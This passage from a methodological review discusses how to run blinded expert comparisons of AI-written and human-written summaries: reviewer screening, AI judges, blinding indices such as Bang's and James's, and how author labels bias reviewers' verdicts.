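But suppose the three reviewers had no preference for short summaries and were just guessing. The AI's win rate would then be 29% with them and 20% without them, so excluding them would correct an error. A low correlation with the other reviewers doesn't show whether someone has an unusual taste or is guessing. Showing each reviewer a few pairs twice helps, because someone with an unusual taste will mostly repeat their choice, while someone who is guessing will repeat it about half the time. Liu and colleagues showed 5% of their samples twice to measure this consistency,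 but they excluded workers based on their correlation with other workers.

In Liu and colleagues' study, screening the reviewers probably didn't cause the preference for human-written summaries, because five AI judges that had not taken the screening test also favoured them.

It is better to test expert reviewers on tasks with known answers than on how often they agree with each other. The team can plant errors in some practice summaries, such as a wrong dose or a missing diagnosis, and check which reviewers find them. Anyone who misses most of the errors shouldn't judge accuracy, but a reviewer who finds them all should stay on the panel, even if they prefer the summary that everyone else dislikes.

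### When disagreement is information

Chen and colleagues gave their four medical experts a written guideline and kept all of them in the results. The experts compared 246 pairs of summaries, all written by outdated AI models (Llama 2 and GPT-3.5), and could choose either summary or declare a tie. All four gave the same answer for 19.2% of pairs, and at least three did for 54%. Choosing among the three answers at random would have produced about 4% and 33%. Average kappa between two experts ranged from 0.04 to 0.24 across datasets, and one pair of experts had a kappa of −0.23 on one dataset.

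Agreement was low even though the reviewers were doctors judging short medical texts by the same written criteria, so an honest panel may not reach 0.70. The result was still useful. Excluding ties, the panel preferred Llama 2's summaries to GPT-3.5's 68% of the time, with a 95% interval from 50% to 85%. Low agreement made this estimate less precise, but comparing more pairs would have narrowed the interval.

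The experts agreed most about summaries of fact-based medical answers, where all four matched in 28% of pairs. They agreed least about summaries of patients' own questions, where all four matched in 12% of pairs in one dataset and 16% in the other. In both of those datasets, the panel's overall verdict was a tie in more than half of the pairs. When two summaries are about equally good, reviewers who have to give an answer will give different ones, and a hospital can take that disagreement as a sign that it doesn't much matter which summary it uses.

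Disagreement is also informative when reviewers split by profession, as radiologists and oncologists did, and as English teachers and crowd workers did over machine-written stories. In such cases there are two answers, and averaging them or persuading the panel to agree on one hides the difference. Disagreement is noise when a reviewer changes their mind on a repeated pair, or withdraws an answer in the meeting after seeing what they overlooked.

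The reviewers' comments in the radiology study show how easily calibration could remove real differences in preference. Clinicians explained 150 of their 680 choices, and half of the explanations cited the level of detail. If a calibration meeting had told everyone to prefer the shorter impression, agreement would have gone up, and GPT-4.1 would probably have lost most of its support among the oncologists. The result would then have reflected the team's preference about detail instead of the oncologists' judgment, which the study had recruited them to provide.

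### AI models as stand-ins for reviewers

An AI judge can read a hundred pairs in minutes and costs very little, which is a reason to let one replace some of the panel. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-ReSum* that AI evaluators track human ratings of summaries much better than older measures that count shared words, especially on the quality of the language, but that is the quality a study least needs experts to judge.

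Claims that an AI judge matches experts should be checked against their definition of a match. GPT-4 agreed with at least one of Chen and colleagues' four experts in 83% of pairs. But if four experts each answered at random among three options, any answer would match at least one of them 80% of the time. These experts weren't answering at random, so the true baseline is lower, but the test is still very easy. GPT-4's agreement with single experts ranged from 37% to 51%. It also changed its verdict in about a quarter of pairs when the summaries swapped places.

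AI judges may favour AI writing, which is a particular concern when comparing human and AI authors. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine small models, with one to 12 billion parameters, choose between human-written and AI-written summaries of about 100 words. They showed each pair in both orders and counted a win only if the judge chose the same text both times. The judges rarely chose the human-written summary. Most chose the AI-written one more often when it shared fewer words and phrases with the human one, even when a model with only a billion parameters had written it.

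Fang and colleagues call this a bias, which may be right, but they had no human reviewers to compare the judges with. Half of their human-written summaries came from CNN/DailyMail, whose references are weak, so some of the judges' choices may have been correct. They made the most similar summaries by having models rephrase the human ones, so it isn't surprising that the judges didn't consistently prefer either version.

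Larger models gave almost the opposite result. The five judges in Liu and colleagues' study preferred the human-written summaries in 70% to 95% of comparisons, slightly more often than the crowd workers did. The judges scored each quality separately, and the team excluded each model's scores for its own summaries. This was necessary because including Claude's scores for its own summaries cut the human lead over Claude on faithfulness from 0.49 points to 0.26. Since Claude was only one of five judges, it must have scored its own summaries over a point higher than the other judges did, on a five-point scale.

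A comparison of peer reviews gives the most striking recent result for AI judges. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, took 134 reviews that well-paid experts had written of 124 draft papers, and had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same papers. The judge was GPT-5.5, from a different company, so that it wouldn't be marking a relative's work. It preferred the AI-written review in 132 pairs and the human-written one in none, and in the other two its verdict depended on the order. (EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) points out that one of the paper's figures appears to show 134 out of 134.)

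King and Worthington used three former journal editors as well as an AI judge. Each editor judged ten blinded pairs, and together they chose the AI-written review 26 times out of 30. The editors hadn't read the papers, but a separate check of claims against the manuscripts found errors in 5.5% of the assessments for AI-written reviews and 15.9% for human-written ones. When GPT-5.5 judged the reviews again with access to the paper, it still chose the AI-written one in at least 132 of 134 pairs, according to Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*. The team also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether style affected the AI judge's choices, and the same test would suit summaries.

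The editors and the AI judge favoured the same side, but the editors chose it 87% of the time and the judge 100%. With only 30 human judgements, the true difference between them is uncertain. A bias of a few points towards AI writing wouldn't matter in a comparison this one-sided, but it could easily decide one as close as the emergency-department study, and a team can't know beforehand how close its own will be.

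AI judges are more useful before the human reviewers start, when they can help choose pairs for the calibration meeting. Chen and colleagues found that, for patients' questions and doctor–patient conversations, experts often disagreed on the pairs where GPT-4's verdict changed with the order. A team can run an AI judge over a pool of spare pairs and add a few of those with changing verdicts to the meeting. The team should leave these pairs out of the agreement figure, which needs pairs drawn at random, but they are likely to give the reviewers plenty to discuss.

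## Testing whether the blinding held

The simplest way to test whether the blinding held is to ask reviewers which summary in each pair they think was AI-written. The question takes a few seconds to answer, but the results depend on its wording and timing, and a correct guess doesn't necessarily mean that the blinding failed.

### How to ask

Researchers can ask reviewers to guess who wrote each summary, or to guess which summary in a pair a human wrote. Hack and colleagues asked their eight urologists whether a human or an AI had written each abstract, and allowed "Unsure" as an answer. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges saw two documents side by side and answered "Which one was written by a human?" The second question suits a pairwise study better because a reviewer can't call both summaries human. If some pairs contain two human-written summaries, reviewers also need the option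 to answer that neither was written by an AI.

Reviewers can also use a graded scale to rate how likely each text is to be AI-generated, which records how strongly they lean. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), admissions officers rated 50 human-written and 50 AI-written essays this way on a six-point scale. A scale shows how strongly reviewers lean only if they use its range, and one officer gave nearly every essay a 2, "moderately likely human", whether a human or an AI had written it.

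Researchers disagree about whether to offer "unsure" as an answer. Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, recommend leaving it out because how often people choose it depends heavily on who asks and how. In their heart trial, patients were asked whether they thought they had received the real procedure or a sham one. At one site, 8 of 28 patients (29%) said they didn't know, compared with 52 of 72 (72%) at another. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* describes another objection, that some people may say "don't know" to appear balanced. But without the option, people who dislike guessing may skip the question.

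A two-step question avoids most of this. Reviewers first say whether they know which summary the AI wrote, and those who are unsure then have to pick one. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) gives figures from a 1994 cholesterol drug trial that used this method. Among participants who first said they didn't know, 48% of those on the drug and 44% of those on placebo then guessed the drug, so they don't seem to have known which they were taking.

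It also helps to ask reviewers how confident they are in their guesses and why they made them. Webster, Bishop and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials*, recommend asking for reasons because a correct guess can have harmless causes. The reasons can show whether a reviewer guessed from a summary's style, such as its em dashes, or from its content, such as a missing biopsy result.

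Reviewers should guess whether AI or a human wrote each summary after all the quality scoring, with their earlier answers locked. A reviewer who has just guessed "AI" may adjust the quality score to match that guess. Hack and colleagues list the authorship judgement first among their questions and the quality rating third, so the guesses could have partly influenced their quality ratings.

Even if reviewers guess who wrote each summary only after scoring the pair, they will expect the question from the second pair onwards. The team can avoid this by waiting until reviewers have scored everything, then showing them the pairs again and asking for their guesses. Rereading 20 pairs of 100-word summaries takes about 17 minutes. Having seen every text, reviewers may now recognise an author they missed the first time, so the result will somewhat overstate what they knew while scoring. That seems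 a smaller problem than having them think about authorship throughout.

Reviewers shouldn't learn whether their guesses were right until the study is over, because that feedback would gradually unblind them. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants who received feedback partly unlearned a mistaken assumption about AI writing.

### Primary care: reviewers who could tell

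The study by Shemtob and colleagues is one of the clearest examples of blinding that didn't hold. Its seven doctors wrote 70 simulated patient records, each with ten consultations over at least two years. Three of them then rated two summaries of each record, one by GPT-4 and one by a colleague, for a total of 420 ratings. They had the full record to check the summaries against.

All seven doctors co-authored the paper. They had attended two 90-minute workshops, where they practised on trial records and agreed on how to write and rate the summaries.

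The doctors' summaries scored an average of 7.39 out of 10 and GPT-4's scored 7.00 (p = 0.02), although GPT-4 had the higher average on 25 of the 70 records. Reviewers found inaccuracies 11 times in GPT-4's summaries and 12 times in the doctors'. GPT-4 was less likely to leave out something important. Its main weakness was superfluous information. Reviewers agreed that a summary had none in 40.5% of ratings for GPT-4's summaries, compared with 91.9% for the doctors'.

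Nobody had told the reviewers who wrote which summary, but they identified the author correctly 89.8% of the time:

| Actual author | Guessed human | Guessed AI | Unsure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 192 | 10 | 8 | 210 |
| GPT-4 | 16 | 185 | 9 | 210 |

Several features of the study probably helped the reviewers tell which summaries were GPT-4's. They saw both summaries of each record, so recognising one also identified the other. Each reviewer had also written ten summaries to the same brief as GPT-4, and by the end had rated 30 of its summaries. Shemtob and colleagues acknowledge that recognising the source may have raised the scores of the doctors' summaries, if reviewers believed that doctors summarise better than AI.

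### Bang's index and James's index

Bang's blinding index, from 2004, is calculated separately for each kind of summary:

(correct guesses − incorrect guesses) ÷ all answers, including "unsure"

The index runs from −1, when every guess is wrong, through 0, when right and wrong guesses are equal in number, to 1, when every guess is right. For GPT-4's summaries it is (185 − 16) ÷ 210, or 0.80, and for the doctors' it is (192 − 10) ÷ 210, or 0.87. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues mention 0.2 or 0.3 as rough limits for acceptable blinding, but advise against relying on such limits.

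James's index, from 1996, gives a single number for the whole study. A score of 0 means that everyone guessed right, 0.5 is what coin-tossing would produce, and 1 means that everyone was unsure. The formula is:

[1 + u + (1 − u) × (w − e) ÷ e] ÷ 2

Here u is the share of all answers that are "unsure", w is the share of definite guesses that are wrong, and e is the share that would be wrong if guesses were unrelated to authorship. In the primary-care study u is 0.040, w is 0.065 and e is 0.50, so the index is 0.10.

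When reviewers make the same number of definite guesses about each kind of summary, the formula reduces to the share of all answers that are wrong or unsure. Here that share is 43 out of 420, which is again 0.10. An "unsure" answer therefore counts towards good blinding as much as a wrong guess. In Bang's index, "unsure" only pulls the result towards zero.

### Urology: reviewers who mostly couldn't

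Hack and colleagues' urologists made 480 judgements, 14 of them "unsure". In the rest, they identified 49.3% of the AI-written abstracts and 62.4% of the human-written ones. The published percentages work out to these counts:

| Author of the abstract | Called human | Called AI | Unsure | Bang's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 73 | 44 | 3 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69 | 46 | 5 | −0.19 |
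| GPT-5.5 | 51 | 67 | 2 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57 | 59 | 4 | 0.02 |

The urologists could hardly tell Claude's abstracts from human ones. Among definite answers, they called 62.4% of the human abstracts human, but also 60% of Claude's. The 62.4% therefore reflects a lean towards answering "human" rather than skill at recognising human writing. They called only 43% of GPT-5.5's abstracts human. Those abstracts also received the lowest quality ratings, 3.21 out of 5 against 3.52 for the human ones. The many numbers in GPT-5.5's abstracts may explain both results.

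Eight reviewers are too few to rank the models reliably. They agreed with one another about authorship no more often than expected by chance. One reviewer gave nine of the 14 "unsure" answers, and excluding that reviewer made the differences in recognition between the human abstracts and those by GPT-5.5 and Gemini statistically significant.

Reviewers were no more accurate when they were confident. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 262 of their definite answers, and about 52% of these were correct, compared with 53% of all definite answers. A team therefore can't use confidence to identify the reviewers who knew the answer. The rating is still useful because it shows how strongly reviewers believed their guesses, and a firm belief can affect a score even if it is wrong.

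It is unclear why recognition was so much better in primary care, but several differences may have contributed. The urologists never read two versions of a study in a row, the AI models in the urology study were more than two years newer, and journal abstracts follow a formula that a model can easily copy. Experts can sometimes recognize the writing of newer models too. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four experts correctly identified 79% of AI-written research proposals and 72% of human-written ones.

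*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, reports that university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts, while psychologists and psychotherapists couldn't distinguish AI advice from expert advice. Because results vary this much, a team can't cite another study's recognition rate as evidence that its own blinding held.

### What the indices get wrong

Petroff and colleagues object to Bang's index mainly because it treats blinding as having failed when both groups lean toward the same guess. In one acupuncture trial they re-examined, 33 of 44 patients who received acupuncture and 36 of 45 who received a sham thought they had received acupuncture. Bang's index is 0.50 for the first group and −0.60 for the second, both far from zero. Yet the two groups' beliefs were almost the same, so they could hardly have created a difference between the groups.

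They propose a simpler index, the difference between the two groups in how often people make the same guess. For the acupuncture trial it is 75% minus 80%, or −0.05. In the urology study, using how often reviewers guessed "human", it is 0.02 between human abstracts and Claude's, and 0.19 between human abstracts and GPT-5.5's. For the primary-care study it is 0.84, if the "unsure" answers are split evenly between the two guesses.

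James's index has a different problem, which is that very different situations can produce the same value. It equals 1 when everyone is unsure, but also when everyone guesses wrong. It equals 0.5 when everyone guesses at random, but also when half the reviewers are unsure and the other half know for certain who wrote each summary, which means half the judgements were unblinded.

A large share of "unsure" answers can make James's index look reassuring. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues include a 2023 trial in which cardiologists reviewed initial readings of heart scans by an AI system or a sonographer. About 43% of the answers were "don't know", and James's index was 0.68, well above the usual limit of 0.5. When the cardiologists did guess, they attributed 57% of the AI's readings and 42% of the sonographers' readings to the AI. Petroff's index is 0.14, so they could tell the two apart slightly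 better than chance.

Muñoz Laguna and colleagues, including Heejung Bang, after whom Bang's index is named, argue that the three indices complement one another. Pairwise comparisons allow an easier solution, which is to ask reviewers which of the two summaries AI wrote. Every definite answer then labels one summary as AI-written and the other as human-written, so reviewers can't lean towards "human" for both. Bang's index is therefore the same for the AI-written and human-written summaries, and Petroff's objection no longer applies.

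In the earlier invented example of partial blinding, reviewers guessed right in 60 of 100 pairs, guessed wrong in 20 and had no opinion in 20. Bang's index is therefore 0.40, with a margin of error of about 0.16. If every reviewer had guessed by coin toss, the index would have been between −0.20 and 0.20 in about 95 of 100 such studies. A study of this size can detect blinding that failed badly, but it can't show that the index is below 0.2. A team should publish the counts along with its chosen index so that readers can calculate the others.

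### What a right guess means

The headache specialists in Lozano and colleagues' study correctly picked out the human-written summary in 32 of 50 attempts (64%). They had to pick one summary out of four, so chance was 25%, and their score is not directly comparable to the similar 62.4% for human abstracts in urology. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms* (Cheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), raters chose among five degrees of AI involvement and were right 19% of the time, almost exactly the 20% expected by chance.

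The formula for agreement beyond chance makes such results comparable. It gives (0.64 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 0.52, for the headache study and 0.80 for the primary-care study. The specialists clearly recognised something, but it is hard to say what.

Reviewers may have guessed that the summary they liked best was the human-written one. They ranked the specialist's summary first in 26 of the 50 sets, so this guess would have been right 52% of the time, even if they had noticed no typing errors or stock phrases. Style would then account for only the rise from 52% to 64%.

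The reasons the reviewers gave fit this explanation fairly well. The most common were focus (14 mentions), completeness (12), the quality of the references (12) and conciseness (10), all qualities of a good summary. Human slips such as typing errors came up only four times. In one example, the word "oxygen" was missing after "inhalation of 100%". AI mistakes, such as calling the summary a systematic review, also came up four times.

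Lozano and colleagues point out that reviewers who guessed right mentioned several of these features more often. But there were 32 right guesses and 18 wrong ones, and the differences mostly shrink when the counts are converted to percentages. Completeness came up in 25% of right guesses and 22% of wrong ones. The gap was larger for expert judgement, which came up in 22% of right guesses and 6% of wrong ones. One reviewer praised an author who seemed to be helping readers "interpret the data as a clinician". If this help revealed that a specialist had written the summary, the reviewer was right both to guess "human" and to give the summary a higher score.

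The padding in GPT-4's primary-care summaries is also both a fault and a sign of AI authorship. A high blinding index therefore shows that reviewers could tell AI-written summaries from human-written ones, but not that knowing the author changed any score.

A low blinding index can also mislead, because reviewers may notice a difference between the texts but draw the wrong conclusion about which is human. Participants in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* found the human-written text easier to read in only about 30% of pairs, but they tended to assume that the more readable text was human. If reviewers of summaries did the same, any prejudice in favour of human authors would benefit the AI system.

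### Why CONSORT dropped the test

Medical researchers have argued about these problems for decades. The 2001 version of CONSORT, a checklist for reporting clinical trials, included an item on how the success of blinding was assessed. Schulz, Altman and Moher (2010), in *CONSORT 2010 Statement*, explain that the next version dropped the item because of a lack of evidence supporting the practice and theoretical doubts about whether such tests are valid.

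The theoretical doubts go back largely to the trial researcher Dave Sackett, who called testing for blinding a "mug's game". Webster and colleagues recount his example of a stroke-prevention trial of aspirin and a drug called sulfinpyrazone. The clinicians expected sulfinpyrazone to work better, so they assumed that patients who did well were taking it, but aspirin worked better. Their guesses reflected patients' progress and their own expectations, so they were poor evidence of whether the blinding had held.

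The EQUATOR Network's *20b. How blinding was achieved* notes that the 2025 CONSORT guideline for reporting trials still has no item on testing whether blinding held. It explains that people often know how the patient has fared by the time they guess which treatment was given, so a correct guess may only mean that the treatment worked. It does encourage researchers who run a test to report the results completely, with their limitations. *Sham controls in device trials for chronic pain* cites a review in which only 31 of 1,599 blinded trials reported a test.

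Webster and colleagues think the item was removed too quickly. They reply to Sackett that if clinicians' hunches differ between the two groups, they can distort the results whether or not they are correct, and that a test would reveal such a difference. Almost all the experts consulted for a related guideline on placebo trials also wanted researchers to measure and report blinding.

The objection is in one respect stronger for summaries. A trial can ask patients to guess their treatment early, before it has had time to work. Reviewers see a summary's quality as soon as they read it, so at no point would their guesses reflect only how well its source was hidden. The question is still worth asking to record what reviewers believed, as long as nobody treats the answers as a pass-or-fail test of the blinding. Without it, readers of Shemtob and colleagues' paper would have seen the word "blind"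 and not known that reviewers correctly identified the author nine times out of ten.

### Re-analysing by guess

A common remedy for failed blinding is to repeat the analysis using only the judgements in which reviewers were wrong or unsure about which summary was AI-written. The reasoning is that these reviewers didn't know who wrote each summary, so that knowledge can't have biased them.

Webster and colleagues cite a well-known trial of vitamin C for colds in which the vitamin pills tasted sour and the placebo sweet, and many participants worked out which they had. Vitamin C seemed to help overall, but the researchers found no benefit among participants who had remained blinded. Webster and colleagues conclude that testing the blinding prevented a mistake.

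Excluding participants who guessed their treatment correctly can't show whether broken blinding caused an apparent benefit. In a vitamin C trial, someone who takes the vitamin and has only a mild cold may guess "vitamin C" because the cold was mild. Excluding correct guessers then removes the vitamin-takers who did best and the placebo-takers who did worst, so a real benefit could disappear.

In an invented example, reviewers judge 200 pairs of summaries without any prejudice and prefer the AI-written one in 120 of them, a 60% win rate. They are unsure who wrote which summary in a fifth of the pairs, and this share is the same whichever summary they prefer. In the other pairs they guess from quality, and three times out of four they guess that the summary they prefer is the human-written one.

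Of the 120 pairs in which they prefer the AI-written summary, 24 are unsure, 72 are wrong guesses and 24 are right. Of the 80 in which they prefer the human-written one, 16 are unsure, 16 are wrong and 48 are right. The second column below shows the resulting win rates, and the third shows what happens if reviewers instead assume, equally often, that their favourite is by AI:

| Pairs in the analysis | AI win rate if reviewers take their favourite for human | AI win rate if reviewers take their favourite for AI |
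|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong or unsure guesses | 75% (96 of 128) | 43% (48 of 112) |
| Right guesses | 33% (24 of 72) | 82% (72 of 88) |

The reviewers' preferences are the same in both columns, and authorship never influenced them. Yet the re-analysis moves a 60% win rate either well above 60% or below 50%, depending on what reviewers assume about AI writing. The difference in win rate between right and wrong guesses would look like strong evidence of prejudice even though there was none.

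Using only the unsure answers gives the correct 60% in this example because uncertainty was unrelated to preference. In a real study, reviewers are probably most often unsure when the two summaries are similar, so the result would move towards 50%. This method may also leave very few judgements. In the primary-care study, 43 of the 420 ratings had a wrong or unsure guess. Of these, 25 were for GPT-4's summaries, probably the ones that read most like a doctor's.

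It is more informative to keep all the judgements and calculate how strong a prejudice would explain the result. If reviewers give extra points to summaries they believe a human wrote, the comparison is off by roughly those points multiplied by Petroff's index. In the primary-care study, the doctors led by 0.39 points and the index was 0.84, so an extra 0.47 points out of 10 for summaries that reviewers attributed to a colleague would account for the whole lead. Such a small prejudice is easy to imagine, and the study can't rule it out. For Claude's abstracts in urology, where the index was 0.02, the same prejudice would shift the comparison by about a hundredth of a point.

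A team can also test the blinding before the main study begins. A few clinicians who won't be on the panel read some spare pairs, guess which summary in each was written by AI, and explain their guesses. According to the EQUATOR Network's guidance, such checks before a trial can reduce the risk of unblinding. If the clinicians mention a stray heading or an odd font, the team can still fix it.

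## Biases that blinding removes and biases it leaves

A reviewer who works out that an AI system wrote one of the summaries may still judge it fairly. Researchers test how much this belief matters by attaching author labels to texts, some true and some false, and measuring how much people's verdicts change.

### What a label does to the same text

Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, had crowd workers read a news article and two short summaries of it. One was the news site's own, and the other came from GPT-4o, Claude 2 or a small Llama model. The workers chose the summary that presented the most relevant information clearly. One group saw no author labels, a second group saw true labels, and a third saw the labels swapped. The team did the same with rewritten Wikipedia introductions and with persuasive paragraphs. These are the shares of workers who chose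 the human-written text, each based on 1,800 choices:

| Texts | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Average of the two labelled groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% | 42.2% |
| Wikipedia introductions | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% | 48.2% |
| Persuasive paragraphs | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 47.7% |

The effects of the labels cancel out in the last column because the human-written text carries each label in one of the two groups, and the result there is close to the result without labels. For the news summaries, the labels moved the result by about 19 points in each direction, while the texts moved it only 8 points from an even split.

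The "over 30%" preference for texts labelled as human in the paper's abstract is a relative increase. True labels raised the human-written news summaries' share by 16 percentage points.

The 19-point figure is probably too high for a study with doctors. The workers earned $0.60 for a task that took a median of four minutes, including reading the article, and someone in a hurry can choose by the label alone. A doctor who has just read a patient's record has more information on which to base a choice.

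In a study that rates summaries one at a time, the equivalent design crosses the true author with the stated author. The average scores out of 10 in this example are invented:

| | Labelled as human-written | Labelled as AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a human | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Written by AI | 7.8 | 7.2 |

The AI-written summaries score 0.4 points higher than the human-written ones under either label, which is the effect of the text. Both kinds of summary score 0.6 points higher when labeled as human-written than when labeled as AI-written. If reviewers saw only true labels, the human-written summaries would therefore win narrowly, 7.4 to 7.2, whereas under perfect blinding the AI-written summaries would lead by 0.4 points.

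The two effects don't always separate this cleanly. Suppose the AI-written summaries labelled as AI scored 6.8 instead of 7.2. The AI label would then lower the scores of AI-written summaries by a full point and those of human-written ones by only 0.6. Perhaps reviewers check a summary more carefully when they think a machine wrote it, and the AI-written ones had more mistakes to find. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), an experiment in which people edit research abstracts, notes that readers often report looking for factual errors in AI-generated text. If reviewers do this, the label makes them better at part of their job, and a blinded study needs another way to get them to check both summaries that carefully.

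### Other label experiments, and the few with experts

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg used the two-by-two design for short stories in their preprint *Bot or not*. Each of 1,498 adults read one story, written by either a human or ChatGPT. The researchers told half of them that a human had written it and the other half that ChatGPT had. Readers found the AI-written story better and more absorbing, but they also gave higher ratings when they believed the author was human.

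Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) gives a larger sample of 1,682 and reports that the AI-written stories led by 6% for quality and 8% for engagement. Believing that a human had written an AI story added another 3%. The text therefore had a larger effect than the label, the reverse of the result for the news summaries.

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people rated medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI system or both. They rated advice with the human label as more reliable than advice with the AI label, by 0.28 standard deviations (0.13 to 0.43), and as more empathic by 0.27. A difference of 0.28 means that a randomly chosen rating from the human-label group would be higher than one from the AI-label group about 58% of the time. Advice with the joint label did no better than advice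 with the AI label. The labels did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand.

Not every experiment has found a penalty for AI labels. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people a story of about 200 words with a human label, an AI label or no label. The labels had no reliable effect on ratings of creativity, enjoyment or originality, or on willingness to recommend the story, although readers thought the stories labelled as human had taken far longer to write. With about 85 people per label, the margin of error on a difference between two labels is about 0.3 standard deviations, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the one for medical advice.

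Pairwise comparisons may provoke more prejudice against AI writing than experiments with single texts. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes a "Replicant Effect", in which people trust AI-written content less when they believe they are looking at a mix of AI-written and human-written texts. A reviewer who knows the design of a pairwise study believes this about every pair.

Hiding the author probably works better than asking reviewers to be fair. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports that the penalty for AI-generated creative writing persisted even when the researchers tried to reduce it.

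Experts may have the opposite bias. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians received correct diagnostic advice labelled as coming from an AI system or a human radiologist, and they rated the advice labelled as AI higher. Of the experiments described here, only Zhu and colleagues' used summaries and only the X-ray study used physicians. None had experts judge labelled summaries, so a team planning a clinical comparison can't use them to estimate the size of the bias, or even its direction.

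The team could measure the bias from labels by showing spare pairs to clinicians from outside the panel. Half the clinicians would see true labels and half would see swapped ones. If the effect is as large as it was among the crowd workers, about 25 choices in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. If it is a third as large, the team would need about 250 in each group, which is more than most teams can collect. The team should explain the deception afterwards to the clinicians who saw swapped labels.

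The labels should be neutral too. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), an experiment on literary style, the first labels named GPT-4 and the celebrated French author Raymond Queneau, so any bias might have come from respect for Queneau. The researchers repeated the experiment with the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with an AI described as award-winning. The bias was about the same size each time. AI judges were biased in the same direction, so replacing human reviewers with a model does not prevent label bias.

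### How style can carry the bias past a blind

Hiding the label does little to reduce bias if reviewers can tell from the text whether an AI or a person wrote the summary. The more their correct guesses outnumber their wrong ones, the larger the remaining error.

Zhu and colleagues measured both workers' guesses and the effect of labels for the same summaries. Workers who saw no labels correctly identified the human-written news summary 56.9% of the time, or about 14 more right guesses than wrong ones in every 100. If a guess influenced them as much as a label, the human-written summaries would gain 14% of the 19-point label effect, or about 2.6 points. The actual gain was 2.8 points, from a 42.2% share with the labels cancelled out to 45.0% without labels.

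Such a close match is partly luck, because each percentage has a margin of error of about two points. These workers also had to guess the author just before choosing, which probably made the guess influence their choice more than if they had been asked at the end.

If the surplus were as large as in the primary-care study by Shemtob and colleagues (about 84 in 100), the same label effect would lower the AI system's win rate from a true 58% to an observed 42%. Even a third of that effect would change the result of a close study.

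A study of literary prose offers more evidence on how recognisable style and preference are connected. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had AI models and graduates of leading US writing programmes imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. The results were judged in blinded pairs by 28 of these graduates and by 516 college-educated general readers.

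The AI-written excerpts came in two versions. For the first, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the human writers. For the second, the team fine-tuned ChatGPT, meaning that it trained the model further, on the complete works of each of 30 of the authors. The published odds ratios correspond to these win rates for the AI-written excerpts:

| Readers and question | AI with instructions only | Fine-tuned AI |
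|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers, quality of writing | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, quality of writing | 57% | 70% |

(The odds ratios look more dramatic than the win rates. The 74% in the first row appears in the paper as an odds ratio of 8.16, because the calculation divides the AI text's odds of winning by the human text's odds in the same pairs. That squares the ordinary odds of 74 to 26.)

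Fine-tuning also made the excerpts much harder for software to identify as AI-written. Pangram, an AI-detection program, flagged 97% of the excerpts written from instructions alone and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. For excerpts written from instructions alone, the odds that trained writers would choose one for its quality fell by a factor of about seven between those Pangram scored least likely to be AI and those it scored most likely. General readers showed no such pattern, and it largely disappeared among the trained writers for the fine-tuned excerpts.

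The trained writers may have recognised AI prose and marked it down until fine-tuning hid where it came from. Alternatively, they may have marked it down because the features that give AI prose away are bad writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that stylistic features, mainly the density of clichés, accounted for about 16% of the link between detector score and preference, and a trained writer would object to clichés in human writing too. Fine-tuning removed clichés and taught the model the author's style, so it probably improved the excerpts as well as making them harder to identify.

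The detector's scores can't show whether prejudice contributed to the trained writers' dislike of the unimproved excerpts, because they don't measure what readers believe. Readers may suspect different texts from the ones a detector flags. A better test would falsely label the unimproved excerpts as human-written. If the trained writers then liked them more, some of the original penalty was due to prejudice. It is also unclear how much of this applies to summaries, where style is a smaller part of what reviewers judge.

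Practised readers may show a similar pattern outside fiction. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 annotators who had experience of AI text and were good at distinguishing it from human writing. Their preferences were evenly split overall, but they had a strong tendency to favour the AI text when they couldn't clearly identify the source. This could reflect prejudice against recognisable AI writing, or the annotators may have judged the texts on quality and the AI texts that were hardest to spot were also the best.

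Beliefs about authorship can also affect scores without favoring either side. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, mental health clinicians rated psychological advice without knowing its source. They guessed the source about as accurately as chance, but consistently rated advice higher when they believed an expert had written it. They attributed the AI's advice to experts about as often as they did the experts' own advice, so any prejudice would have added noise to both sets of scores without biasing the comparison. They may also have had no prejudice and assumed that the better advice came from an expert.

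### Polish and content

Even if reviewers cannot tell who wrote a summary, their choices depend on what they like and what they fail to notice. Many like prose that is easy to read.

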